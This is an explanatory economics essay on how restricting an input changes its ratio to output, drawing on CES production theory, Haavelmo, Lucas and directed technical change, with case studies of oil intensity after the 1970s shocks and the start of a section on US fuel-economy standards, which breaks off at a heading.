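# Historical cases where restricting an input changed its relationship to output

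## What it means for an input-output relationship to change

An input-output relationship links the quantity of a resource that a factory, industry or whole economy uses to the quantity it produces. Economists often express it as input intensity, the amount of input per unit of output, such as barrels of oil per $1,000 of gross domestic product (GDP) or hours of labour per tonne of tomatoes. These ratios usually change slowly, which makes them convenient for forecasting. A forecaster who assumes that the ratio of oil to GDP is fixed, and who expects 10% less oil next year, would predict 10% less GDP.

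The multiplication is valid only if the ratio still holds after the input is restricted, and the evidence that the ratio is steady comes mostly from years when nobody restricted it. There are enough past restrictions to examine. The American Civil War cut British mills off from their main supply of cotton in the 1860s. The United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers, in 1964, and set fuel-economy standards for cars in the 1970s. Arab producers embargoed oil in 1973. Western states kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War. In 2022, Germany lost most of its Russian gas, and the United States began to withhold advanced chips from Chinese AI developers. To compare these cases, we need to know what kind of change to look for, because a ratio can fall for largely unrelated reasons.

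### Three ways for intensity to fall

Suppose an economy produces aluminium and haircuts in equal value. A dollar of aluminium takes ten units of electricity and a dollar of haircuts takes one, so the economy uses an average of 5.5 units per dollar of output. Power then becomes scarce, and customers shift their spending until aluminium makes up a quarter of sales. The average drops about 41%, to 3.25, because the country produces a different mix of goods and services, even though no smelter or barber uses less electricity per dollar of output than before. If the country now imports the missing aluminium, total world electricity use may not fall.

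Producers can also replace the scarce input with another, using methods they already know. A factory short of gas can burn oil in a dual-fuel boiler, or it can insulate its pipes, which substitutes capital for gas. New technology, by contrast, is a method that did not exist before the restriction, such as an engine design that does the same work with less fuel.

Hicks (1932) drew the same distinctions in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his *Theory of Wages*. He found that when the relative prices of factors of production (labour, capital and other inputs) change, demand may shift towards goods that use more of the cheaper factor, producers may adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable, and they may search for new ones. He included in the second category the spread of equipment from firms that already had it to firms that previously could not afford it, and thought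 this possibly the most important case. He called all three changes substitution and doubted that one could really separate them.

For forecasting, it is worth trying to distinguish between the use of known methods, invention and a change in the product mix. Known methods are available quickly but run out, while invention takes longer and may not come at all. A change in the product mix means that somebody goes without the old goods or buys them elsewhere. The data rarely show which of these has happened. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, point out that if services need less energy than manufacturing, an expanding service sector can look like energy-saving technology in national figures. They add that the expansion might itself be a response to expensive energy. They repeated the measurement for manufacturing alone,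 which reduces the problem but does not remove it, since manufacturers can change their product mix too.

### The production function and a worked example

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. Hicks explained that it is zero if a unit of product always requires the same quantity of the input, and infinite if the inputs are practically identical. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, Joan Robinson introduced the measure independently in 1933. The article defines it as the percentage change in the proportions of two inputs divided by the percentage change in the rate at which one can replace the other at the margin. In competitive markets, that rate equals the ratio of their prices. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore means that when an input's relative price rises by 10%, producers cut its relative use by about 5%. Economists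 call inputs complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

The usual way to build this number into a model is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. For one scarce input E and a bundle X of everything else, it reads:

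Y = [ (1 − s)·(B·X)^r + s·(A·E)^r ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. A and B are technology terms. A measures how much useful service the economy gets from each unit of E, and B measures the same for all other inputs, X. If units are chosen so that all quantities start at 1, s is E's initial share of total cost. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = (B·X)^(1−s)·(A·E)^s.

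Suppose E accounts for 5% of cost and is halved while X, A and B stay fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent r is −1, so output falls to 1/(0.95 + 0.05 × 2) = 1/1.05, or 0.952. At an elasticity of 0.1, r is −9. Halving E then multiplies its term by 2⁹ = 512, which raises the sum in brackets to 26.55 and lowers output to 0.695.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output | Fall in input intensity (E/Y) |
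|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.02 | 47% | 6% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 0% |

The cost share is 5% in every row, so a small share alone doesn't mean that an economy can do without the input. That inference is sound when the elasticity is near one. At 0.02, the value that Hassler and colleagues use for fossil energy in the United States from one year to the next, output falls by nearly as large a percentage as the input.

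Intensity does the opposite, falling by almost half where substitution is easy, even without any invention, and barely moving where substitution is hard. A large fall in intensity after a restriction is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned to use the input better. A forecaster who assumed a fixed ratio would have been badly wrong in the first two rows and nearly right in the last two.

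Technology enters the formula through A, which appears only multiplied by E. Doubling A while halving E therefore leaves both A·E and output at 1, whatever the elasticity, and intensity halves. People usually mean this case when they say that scarcity made an industry more efficient.

The trouble is that nobody observes A directly. Researchers infer it from output, input use and the input's share of cost, and the inference requires a value for σ:

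A = (Y/E)·(current cost share of E / s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Assuming the wrong σ can make technology appear to change when it hasn't. In the 0.1 row of the table, technology is constant by construction, and E's share of cost rises from 5% to about 96% if each input earns its marginal product (what one more unit of it adds to output). An analyst who assumes an elasticity of 0.02 will calculate from these figures that A has risen by 31%. Hassler and colleagues defend their low value by arguing that higher ones imply implausibly large swings in technology from year to year. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a belief about how technology should behave, and so does the size of any efficiency gain estimated from such a series.

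The elasticity also depends on the time allowed. In the short run equipment and methods are fixed, so a furnace built for gas burns gas. In the long run firms can replace their equipment and change their methods. Earlier research mostly explained the difference by the age of equipment, because each generation of machines uses inputs in the proportions it was designed for. Hassler and colleagues instead keep σ close to zero throughout and let A and B respond to incentives, so that the economy as a whole substitutes much more over decades than over a year. The two accounts can give similar long-run figures, but replacing old machines with better ones already on sale mainly takes investment, while raising A beyond the best existing practice requires successful research.

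### What makes a relationship structural

A structural relationship is one that still holds after the restriction in question. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the standard illustration in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), where he imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tester records the car's top speed at each accelerator position and obtains a very accurate curve relating the two. The curve is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo says such a relation has little autonomy, because it depends on a great many other things staying as they are. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the other parts.

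Haavelmo then stated the point with equations. He described an economy by several relations, one for each part of the mechanism, and solved them together so that every outcome depends only on conditions given from outside. The solved equations describe the observed movements as well as the originals do. But if one original relation changes, the others still hold, by assumption, while the solved equations may all shift. Haavelmo called an equation that combines several others "confluent". Oil per unit of GDP is a good example, since it mixes the technique of production, the price of oil, the range of goods people buy and the policy in force.

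A relationship that has long been stable may still change when an input is restricted. Haavelmo distinguishes a relation's autonomy, which concerns the changes it would withstand, from its persistence in the record, which depends on the changes that happened to occur. A ratio that has held through forty years of cheap and plentiful supply has not been tested by a shortage. Haavelmo also warns that some relationships hold in only one direction. Consumers who have adjusted to a new price may see their choices differently, so they may not return to their old purchases when the old price is restored. Similarly, a manufacturer who scrapped oil-fired boilers during an embargo may continue to use less oil per unit of output after it ends.

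While Haavelmo's working part could be anything, the Chicago macroeconomist Robert Lucas was concerned with people's expectations. His 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* set out what economists now call the Lucas critique. The equations in a forecasting model summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions are sensible responses to the conditions people think they face. When a policy changes, those conditions change, so the decisions and the equations change too. A model may therefore forecast very well for years under one policy and still give no useful guidance about another.

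Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the error can be. The standard estimates treated any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy its machines now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was absent for five years on average and then present for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. He assumed in both cases that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought a more realistic delay would lower the second figure somewhat.

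Expected duration also matters for shortages, though probably in the opposite direction. A firm that expects an embargo to end by spring will run down its stocks and wait, while one that expects it to be permanent will rebuild its plant. An elasticity estimated from a brief price spike is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a lasting ban, even for the same input in the same country. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict a response only when they and the people affected share a view of what is coming, which is more likely when a rule is announced in advance than when decisions are improvised.

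The Lucas critique allows that some estimated relationships remain useful after policy changes, though people sometimes take it to rule this out. Lucas thought it was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting, and he believed economists could estimate how behaviour varies with policy as long as the policy followed a stable and well-understood rule. Finding out how much a particular relationship changes requires evidence.

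A claim that a relationship is structural is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes the relationship is supposed to withstand. Haavelmo described autonomy as a "highly relative concept" because any set of relations may rest on a more basic set. The ratio of oil to output may hold through a boom, when firms run the same machines for longer hours, but fail under an embargo. The CES function with a fixed A may describe a three-month embargo accurately and a ten-year one badly. The ten-year case requires something that holds while A itself changes, namely an account of how inventors choose what to work on.

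In a footnote, Lucas suggested that shifts in production functions due to technological change were probably well described as a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps, so he left them out of his argument. But if inventors respond to scarcity as firms respond to a tax credit, his critique applies to technology as well.

### Directed technical change

Hicks had already proposed that a change in relative prices is itself "a spur to invention", and specifically to invention that economises on whatever has become expensive. He wanted to explain why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital. Wireless was the standard example of a capital-saving invention, and he found it hard to name others. Capital had been growing faster than labour, which had made labour the more expensive factor. He allowed that part of the pattern might be an illusion, since labour-saving machines cause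 more friction and attract more notice. He also considered whether mechanical science simply lent itself to heavy equipment, but thought it unlikely. The Spectator's 1933 review of the book praised his new classification of inventions into "autonomous" and "induced", the induced ones being those that a change in relative prices brings about.

This argument was incomplete. A firm gains as much from saving a dollar of capital as from saving a dollar of labour, so a high wage alone does not give an inventor a reason to save labour rather than capital. The inventor also needs to know how much of each input there is to save on. Later economists modelled this choice, and the most widely used model is from *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002). In it, a price effect encourages inventions for scarce inputs, because the goods made with them sell for more. A market size effect encourages inventions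 for abundant inputs, because those inventions have more users. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs determines which effect is stronger.

In the production function above, a 1% improvement in A raises output by roughly 1% times E's share of cost. That share is E's price times its quantity, divided by total cost. When E becomes scarcer, its price rises and its quantity falls. If E and the other inputs are complements, the price rises proportionally more than the quantity falls, so E's share grows and inventors gain more from improving A. If they are substitutes, E's share shrinks and inventors gain less. This applies Hicks's rule about relative shares to the inventor's decision.

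In the worked example, at an elasticity of 0.1, doubling A adds only 0.6% to output while E is plentiful, but 44% after E has halved. Doubling B, the technology attached to everything else, adds 39% before the cut and 0.4% after. At an elasticity of one, doubling A adds 3.5% both before and after the cut. At an elasticity of two, it adds 4.2% before and 3.0% after, so the shortage makes research on the scarce input somewhat less attractive.

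The theory's central prediction is therefore that invention augments the scarce input when inputs are complements and the abundant one when they are substitutes. The intensity of the scarce input, meaning its use per unit of output, can fall in either case. If a country loses one fuel and another does the same job, engineers will improve the engines that burn the second fuel. Use of the lost fuel per unit of output then drops, perhaps to nothing, although nobody has learnt to get more out of a barrel of it. Someone who saw only that drop could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what would happen if the second fuel ran short too.

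The theory explains the direction of research much better than how quickly it succeeds. A greater reward for improving A does not guarantee that further improvement is physically possible. Hassler and colleagues also assume a fixed total of research effort, so faster progress in saving energy means slower progress in the technology of capital and labour. In their model, if technology grows at rates that nobody chooses, and the scarce resource is a complement whose technology improves too slowly, the resource's share of cost eventually climbs towards 100%. If researchers can redirect their effort, the share settles between zero and 100%, at a level that depends on how much progress in the technology of capital and labour they have to give up.

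## Oil and GDP after the price shocks of the 1970s

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. By January 1974 the official price of Persian Gulf crude had roughly quadrupled. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, but the price stayed high. A second shock began in the winter of 1978–79, when strikes and then revolution in Iran interrupted the country's exports. Prices had more than doubled by 1980, when Iraq invaded Iran and the fighting reduced the oil supply further.

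The world lost less than a tenth of its oil production in each episode, and traders redirected cargoes to the embargoed countries. The lasting restriction was therefore the higher price, which every importer had to pay. If oil and other inputs are complements, the theory of directed technical change predicts that such a price rise will lead inventors to look for ways to save oil. Oil use per unit of GDP had more than halved by 2019, but economists still disagree about how much of that fall the shocks caused.

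### Barrels per $1,000 of GDP

Rühl and Erker (2021), in *Oil Intensity*, compared world oil consumption with world GDP for every year from 1965 to 2019. They measured GDP in constant 2015 prices, which removes the effect of inflation. If all prices quadrupled while people made and bought exactly the same things, barrels per $1,000 of GDP in current dollars would fall by 75%, even though oil use had not changed. Current-dollar figures since 1973 exaggerate the decline in oil use per unit of GDP in the same way.

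The world used 0.97 barrels of oil per $1,000 of GDP (in constant prices) in 1973, the peak of the series, and 0.43 barrels in 2019, a fall of 56%. Total oil consumption still grew by 1.2% a year over the period, because GDP grew faster than oil use per dollar of GDP fell. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) reports that consumption per person peaked in the 1970s, in the United States and worldwide.

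Oil intensity had been rising for decades before 1973, and outside the mostly rich economies of the OECD it kept rising until 1978. World intensity fell fastest in the few years after the Iranian revolution. About 61% of the decline between 1973 and 2019 came after 1984, which implies a level of roughly 0.76 barrels in 1984. Intensity therefore fell by an average of about 0.019 barrels a year from 1973 to 1984, and by about half as much a year over the next 35 years. The difference is smaller in percentage terms, 2.2% a year against 1.6%, because the later declines started from a lower level.

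From 1984 onwards, the oil needed to produce $1,000 of world GDP fell in almost a straight line. Rühl and Erker estimate that it fell by 0.0095 barrels a year, and the line accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. To test the line as a forecast, they fitted it to at least 20 years of data and projected it forward. The average error was 1.7% one year ahead and rose to 5.1% at the longest horizons of up to 14 years.

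A straight line fits these data well, but it would also fit almost any steadily falling series. A curve that falls by a constant percentage, about 1.65% a year, fits the world data slightly better, with an R² of 0.996 against 0.994 for the line. Rühl and Erker prefer the straight line partly because it fits better in the OECD and the European Union, where total oil consumption has already begun to fall.

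The straight line and the constant-percentage curve fit the 35 years of data almost equally well, but their forecasts are very different. Suppose world GDP grows by 3% a year. On the straight line, intensity falls by 0.0095 barrels a year. That drop was about 2.2% of the 2019 level, and it reaches 3% when intensity gets down to 0.32 barrels, around 2031. Oil consumption then starts to shrink. The line must bend at some point, because it would otherwise reach zero in the 2060s. On the constant-percentage curve, consumption grows by about 1.3% a year for as long as the trend continues. The regularity of the data is not enough to establish which forecast is right, which illustrates Haavelmo's distinction between persistence and autonomy.

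### Where other fuels replaced oil

Oil intensity can fall because the economy uses less energy for each unit of GDP, or because it replaces oil with other sources of energy. According to Rühl and Erker's figures, oil supplied 50% of the world's primary energy (energy as found in nature, before conversion into electricity or petrol) in 1973 and 33% in 2019. Dividing oil intensity by oil's share of energy in each year shows roughly how much total energy use per unit of GDP changed.

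| World, constant 2015 prices | 1973 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels of oil per $1,000 of GDP | 0.97 | 0.43 | −56% |
| Oil's share of primary energy | 50% | 33% | −34% |
| Primary energy per unit of GDP (1973 = 100) | 100 | 67 | −33% |

Roughly half of the fall in oil intensity came from other fuels replacing oil, and the other half came from using less energy per unit of GDP.

Other fuels replaced oil mainly in power stations and boilers. Oil had displaced coal there after the Second World War, when it was cheap and convenient, and had become the world's largest fuel by 1964. After the shocks, oil lost these uses to fuels that were now cheaper and whose supply buyers considered less likely to be interrupted. The remaining oil use became concentrated in transport.

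Rühl and Erker attribute the pattern to differences in the equipment that burns the oil. An electricity company with both coal and oil plants can shift generation from oil to coal, sometimes within days, and some plants can burn either fuel. A household with a petrol car cannot switch fuels until it buys another car. It also responds less to fuel prices because fuel is only part of the cost of driving. If fuel makes up a quarter of that cost, doubling its price raises the cost of a journey by 25%.

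Coal, gas and nuclear power stations all existed before 1973, so replacing oil in electricity generation took investment and time but no new science.

After the price shocks of the 1970s, the users who could most easily switch away from oil did so, which left a larger share of the remaining demand in uses where switching was difficult. Rühl and Erker argue that this is why the large price movements after 2000 barely affected the decline in oil use relative to GDP, while those of the 1970s had changed its course. A forecaster who estimated the response to price from 1973 to 1985 and applied it to the 2000s would have predicted far too large a drop in oil use, partly because the earlier shocks had themselves made demand less responsive to price. The comparison is imperfect, because interrupted supply raised prices in the 1970s and booming demand raised them in the 2000s.

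Rühl and Erker attribute the regularity of the decline to the world market in consumer equipment. Cars and home appliances wear out sooner than refineries and power stations, and manufacturers sell similar models in many countries, so improvements spread evenly and a little each year. Oil intensities in the United States, the European Union and China, which together used 47% of the world's oil in 2019, have converged since the 1980s. The argument would explain why the trend was smooth, but not why each generation of equipment should need less oil than the last, which is a question about technology.

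### Backing out energy-saving technology

In their 2019 working paper, Hassler and colleagues tried to measure that technology for the United States from 1949 to 2009. They combined oil, coal and natural gas into a single input, measured by heat content, so that converting a boiler from oil to gas would not count as energy saving. They say results for oil alone look very similar.

In American data, fossil fuel's share of total cost follows its price closely, as one would expect of an input that is hard to replace. The share was about 3% of output in 1949, declined slowly until the first price shock, jumped, fell sharply between 1981 and the late 1990s, and then rose again. This suggests that the elasticity of substitution is low, and that within a year American producers could hardly replace fossil energy at all.

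Hassler and colleagues calculated the technology series by setting the elasticity at 0.02 and solving the production function for A, the useful service obtained from each unit of energy. At that elasticity, doubling energy's cost share changes A by only 1.4%. At 0.5, the same doubling would halve A, and American energy technology would appear to have collapsed in 1974 and recovered as oil became cheap in the 1980s.

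Energy-saving technology improved much faster after the first oil shock. It grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. At those rates, it improved by about 2% in the 24 years before the shock and reached roughly two and a half times its 1973 level by 2009.

With so low an elasticity, the cost share almost drops out of the formula, and A is very nearly output per unit of fossil energy. The take-off in technology is therefore close to a restatement of the fact that American fossil-energy intensity was flat before the shocks and fell after them. The model adds an argument that ordinary substitution could not have produced the fall, but that argument concerns substitution within a year. Over a decade, firms can replace an old furnace with a better one that has been on sale for years, which raises A in the calculation just as an invention would.

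The method also counts some other changes as technology. The fuel index excludes nuclear and hydroelectric power, so a switch from oil to nuclear power looks like energy saving. Hassler and colleagues had no consistent series for the petrol that households burn and treated it as an input to production, so more fuel-efficient family cars also raise measured technology. They divided their two trend lines at 1973, but elsewhere in the paper they place the change in direction at around 1970, slightly before the embargo.

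Later evidence mostly supports the bend. In *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, Känzig and Williamson built a quarterly series for American businesses from 1949 to 2022, excluding household fuel and adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. They still found that energy-saving technology progressed very slowly between 1950 and 1970 and much faster after the oil shocks, although the bend was less pronounced than in the earlier series. A shift from fossil to renewable energy did not explain the bend.

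Känzig and Williamson also estimated the elasticity more convincingly. Fuel prices and fuel use affect each other, so a simple comparison can mislead. They instead used oil supply disruptions and news about oil supply, which move the price for reasons unrelated to that quarter's energy technology. They estimated an elasticity of 0.026, with alternative estimates ranging from 0.006 to 0.045. They could not rule out an elasticity of zero but could confidently rule out one.

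Hassler and colleagues published the 2021 version of the study in the *Journal of Political Economy*. It has the same two main conclusions, that short-run substitution is very low and that energy-saving technology began to advance rapidly when the oil shocks hit. Känzig and Williamson give its central estimate of the elasticity as 0.021. The growth rates of 0.1% and 2.54% come from the 2019 version.

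### The cost in other technology

Efforts to save energy may have slowed other technological progress. In their 2019 paper, Hassler and colleagues estimate that technology for saving capital and labour improved by 1.28% a year on average, with relatively fast growth until about 1970 and slower growth until the mid-1980s. Energy-saving technology improved relatively slowly in the first period and faster in the second. They interpret this as research effort shifting from saving capital and labour to saving energy, and note that the slower growth in capital- and labour-saving technology coincided with the productivity slowdown that economists have long debated.

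They estimated that, near the economy's long-run growth path, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in the technology of capital and labour adds about 1.4 points to growth in energy-saving technology. Because energy is a small part of total cost, those 1.4 points raise output by only about 0.1%. The gain to output equals the loss when energy's cost share is about 7%, which is where the share settles in their model. A calculation based on slower movements in the same data finds about half as much energy-saving growth for the same sacrifice, which raises the long-run share to about 14%. Neither figure warrants much confidence, since the slower movements amount to a comparison of only three periods (before 1973, 1973 to 1983, and after 1983).

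Känzig and Williamson's results only partly fit this account. They found that progress in the technology of capital and labour slows after energy prices rise, but dips only briefly after an improvement in energy-saving technology unrelated to prices. If a fixed stock of researchers were the whole explanation, one might expect a similar loss in both cases. An energy price shock also causes a recession, and firms may cut other kinds of innovation because sales are falling. On the other hand, a breakthrough in energy saving may come from luck rather than additional researchers, in which case it wouldn't take anyone away from other work. The link between the 1970s slowdown and energy research is still a conjecture.

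Patents measure invention more directly, since they don't depend on an assumed elasticity. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994. Hassler and colleagues report that he estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.35 between energy prices and energy patents, so a lasting 10% rise in price goes with about 3.5% more patents. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the price would produce about 27% more. This is good evidence that inventors respond to scarcity, and stronger evidence than the aggregate series provides. Patent counts don't show how much energy the inventions saved, or what other research the inventors would have done.

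### Did the shocks cause the decline?

Oil intensity continued to fall after oil became cheap again, which is hard to explain by price. According to Rühl and Erker's figures, the real price dropped by more than 40% between 1980 and 1985, while intensity fell by 15%. Intensity then kept falling at much the same pace through the 1990s, when oil was cheap.

One popular explanation was that the oil savings caused by high prices lasted after prices fell. A family that insulated its attic in 1980 didn't remove the insulation when heating oil became cheaper, and engineers who had designed a more efficient engine could still build it. Demand would then respond more strongly to price rises than to price falls. Haavelmo described the same possibility when he warned about relationships that hold in only one direction.

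Critics of this view replied that locked-in savings should eventually disappear. Insulation, for example, wears out, and an owner who expects cheap oil has less reason to replace it. Also, if only high prices produce savings, oil intensity should fall when oil is expensive and stay level when it is cheap. World oil intensity did not follow this pattern after 1984.

A slower version of the lock-in argument explains more. An economical engine designed in 1980 saves a little more oil every year as new cars replace old ones, so the effects of one price shock could take fifteen or twenty years to work through. That delay could cover much of the 1990s. The argument is hard to extend to the 2010s, because by then the great majority of cars and boilers from the 1970s had been scrapped.

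In 1993 the energy economist William Hogan compared several models of oil demand, including some in which price rises had larger effects than price falls. According to Rühl and Erker, the most successful model assumed that rises and falls had equally large effects, and included a steady trend towards saving oil regardless of price. It correctly implied that oil intensity would fall considerably further during the 1990s even as total demand grew.

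This was a good forecast, and it counts against the view that the decline needed high prices to continue. But a time trend in a regression doesn't explain the decline. It captures any steady change that the model left out, which could include better engines, fuel-economy rules, the growth of services, and the delayed effects of the 1970s price shocks. Earlier high prices could therefore have caused the trend even if it doesn't depend on current prices.

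The estimated effect of the shocks on oil intensity depends on what would have happened without them. If the downward trend of about 1.65% a year was unrelated to the shocks and would have started in 1973 anyway, intensity would have reached 0.81 barrels by 1984 without them. It actually reached 0.76, so the shocks would have lowered it by about 6%. If intensity would instead have stayed at its 1973 level, the shocks are responsible for the entire 56% fall. The series is consistent with either figure because it only covers what happened with the shocks.

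The price shocks probably caused some, but not all, of the later fall in oil use per unit of GDP. Oil use per unit of GDP rose before 1973, so if a trend toward saving oil already existed, something stronger must have hidden it, presumably the replacement of coal by cheap oil. That replacement would have slowed eventually even without an embargo, because the remaining coal users would have been harder to convert.

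A longer record gives some support to Hogan's side. Shanker and Stern (2018), in *Energy intensity, growth and technical change*, found that total energy use per unit of GDP fell by roughly 1.2–1.5% a year over the past century, both in the United States and worldwide. It kept falling when energy prices were flat or declining, and they infer that much of the decline was independent of price. The decades before 1973, when American energy-saving technology grew by only 0.1% a year, look unusual by comparison. Growth after 1973 exceeded that rate by about 2.4 percentage points a year. If the technology would normally have grown at about the century's average rate of decline in energy intensity, the excess is only 1.0–1.3 points. About half of the apparent effect therefore depends on which years one considers normal, though the comparison is rough because Shanker and Stern cover all energy and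 their average includes the years after the shocks.

The decline continued in the 1990s, when oil was cheap compared with 1980. But over the whole period from 1973 to 2018, the real price of fossil fuels rose by an average of 2.5% a year, or threefold overall, in the data that Hassler and colleagues use in *Finite Resources*. Users had also learned that the price could jump. A company choosing a boiler in 1995 therefore had reasons to avoid oil that a company in 1965 did not, even if the price was low at the time.

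The American shale boom is a case where scarcity eased. After 2009 the annual fall in American oil intensity halved, to 0.006 barrels per $1,000 of GDP, while in the rest of the world it slowed by only a fifth, to 0.008. Much of the difference came from Americans buying larger vehicles. Because the price of oil did not fall until late 2014, and then fell everywhere, Rühl and Erker attribute the American change to new expectations about supply. They infer this by elimination and did not measure what buyers expected. If they are right, expectations about supply have both sped up and slowed the decline in oil intensity, though the shale boom did not undo the savings already made.

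### Separating price shocks from other advances

Känzig and Williamson tested the causal claim more directly, with a statistical model of quarterly American output, energy use, prices and the two kinds of technology. The model forecasts each series from its own past and from the others. Känzig and Williamson then looked for the causes of the movements it failed to forecast.

They identified three disturbances in sequence. The first, an energy price shock, best explains unexpected movements in energy prices four years ahead. The second is unrelated to the first and best explains the technology of capital and labour ten years ahead. The third is unrelated to the first two and best explains energy-saving technology after ten years. They think of the third as a breakthrough not caused by the price of energy.

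A typical price shock immediately raised energy prices by nearly 10%. Output and energy consumption began to fall after about a year, and energy-saving technology improved with a delay. The theory of directed technical change predicts this sequence, which took years. After eight years, price shocks accounted for about a third of the unexpected variation in energy-saving technology, and advances unrelated to prices accounted for most of the rest.

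Price shocks were especially important to the growth of energy-saving technology after the crises of the 1970s. Price-independent advances contributed much more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the American government introduced programmes such as Energy Star, its 1992 label for efficient products. After the price collapse of 2014, price shocks slowed the growth of energy-saving technology, which again suggests that the incentive to save energy falls as well as rises with prices.

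Känzig and Williamson conclude that directed technical change was important but was not the main source of energy saving. Their one-third figure applies to departures from the model's forecast, not to the underlying trend, so it doesn't mean that prices caused a third of the decline. They define "breakthroughs" as whatever remains after removing the other two disturbances. When they checked this interpretation against patents, they found that a surge in energy-saving patents, after allowing for prices, had very similar effects on energy use and output. This makes the label more credible, but a patent from 1992 may still have come from research that began because of prices in 1980.

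The evidence makes it likely that the price shocks caused the turn in the 1970s and much of the steep fall up to 1984. They probably caused a smaller share of the decline since then, but nobody has measured that share well.

### The shift to services

A different explanation is that rich economies moved from manufacturing to services, which need less energy per dollar of output. Rühl and Erker accept that this contributed to the worldwide decline, but add that oil follows the pattern less closely than energy as a whole because people in a growing service economy also buy more cars.

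The growth of services doesn't easily explain the timing. Känzig and Williamson found that the service share of the American economy rose throughout the post-war period, with no break in the 1970s. If anything, it rose more slowly in that decade and picked up in the 1980s. A steady shift can contribute to a steady decline, but it can't explain why a flat trend began to fall. When they added the service share to their model, the estimated effects of energy-saving advances hardly changed.

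Hassler and colleagues also calculated figures for manufacturing. Energy-saving technology accelerated there too after the shocks, though less sharply than in the whole economy, so a change in the product mix may explain some of the national acceleration.

Importing steel and chemicals can also lower the American figures, but the world figures include factories in every country. The fall in the world figure from 0.97 to 0.43 barrels therefore can't be the result of moving production abroad.

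### How much the economy still depends on oil

The less oil an economy uses per unit of GDP, the less a given price rise costs it. If an economy spends 5% of its output on fuel, a 10% price rise adds about 0.5% of output to its fuel bill before anyone adjusts. If it spends 2.5%, the same rise adds half as much. Rühl and Erker use this to partly explain why high oil prices brought on a global recession in the 1970s but not in 2011–14, though they also stress that the 1970s shocks were sudden interruptions of supply.

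In a physical shortage, the damage depends on how easily users can replace the missing fuel within the year. Känzig and Williamson's estimates do not show that this has become easier. They put the elasticity at 0.030 for the whole period from 1949 and 0.023 for the years from 1983, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. The long-run relationship between energy and output changed greatly after 1973, but the short-run relationship seems to have stayed close to fixed proportions.

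In the production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, a sudden 10% cut in fuel lowers output by about 4.5% if fuel accounts for 5% of cost, and by about 3.4% if it accounts for 2.5%. Halving the cost share therefore halves the burden of a price rise but reduces the loss from a shortage by only a quarter. The formula leaves out some protections that real economies have, such as emergency stocks and the option of cutting the least valuable uses first. But stocks run out, and many of the easiest switches away from oil, such as those in power stations, have already been made.

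## Cars under fuel-economy standards

Power stations and boilers switched away from oil after the price shocks of the 1970s, but cars kept burning petrol. In 1975 Congress passed a law to reduce their fuel consumption. Its aim, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026), was to make Americans less dependent on oil from the Middle East. The resulting Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set the average miles per gallon (mpg) that each carmaker's new vehicles must achieve. The standard for passenger cars began at 18 mpg in 1978 and reached 27.5 mpg in 1985. Light trucks, which include pick-ups, vans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs), had a separate, lower standard.

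### A limit on fuel per mile

Gallons per mile is the ratio of input to output in driving. CAFE standards limit this ratio but not the total amount of fuel used, unlike an embargo, which cuts the fuel supply and lets the ratio adjust. A fall in fuel per mile after 1978 may therefore show only that carmakers obeyed the law. To tell whether they became better at saving fuel, we need to know what else about the cars changed. We also need to know how far people drove before we can tell whether the country saved fuel.

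When a rise in oil prices makes petrol more expensive, people have an incentive to drive less and to buy economical cars. CAFE, by contrast, leaves the price of petrol unchanged but reduces the amount used per mile, so driving becomes cheaper once somebody has bought the car.

Miles per gallon is the inverse of fuel intensity (fuel used per mile), so it can mislead about fuel savings. Replacing a 15 mpg car with a 20 mpg one saves 1.7 gallons every 100 miles, while replacing a 30 mpg car with a 40 mpg one saves only 0.8. Regulators therefore average fuel used per mile and convert the result back to miles per gallon. A maker that sells equal numbers of 20 mpg and 40 mpg cars has an official average of 26.7 mpg rather than 30.

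The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model since 1975. According to EPA's *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975 (Text Only)*, the average new vehicle in 2024 went 106% further on a gallon than in 1975, so it used about half as much fuel per mile. It also had 98% more horsepower and weighed 9% more. Fuel economy rose rapidly from 1975 to 1987, declined slowly until 2004, and has risen since then, to a record 27.2 mpg in model year 2024 (EPA, 2026).

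### Better technology or different cars

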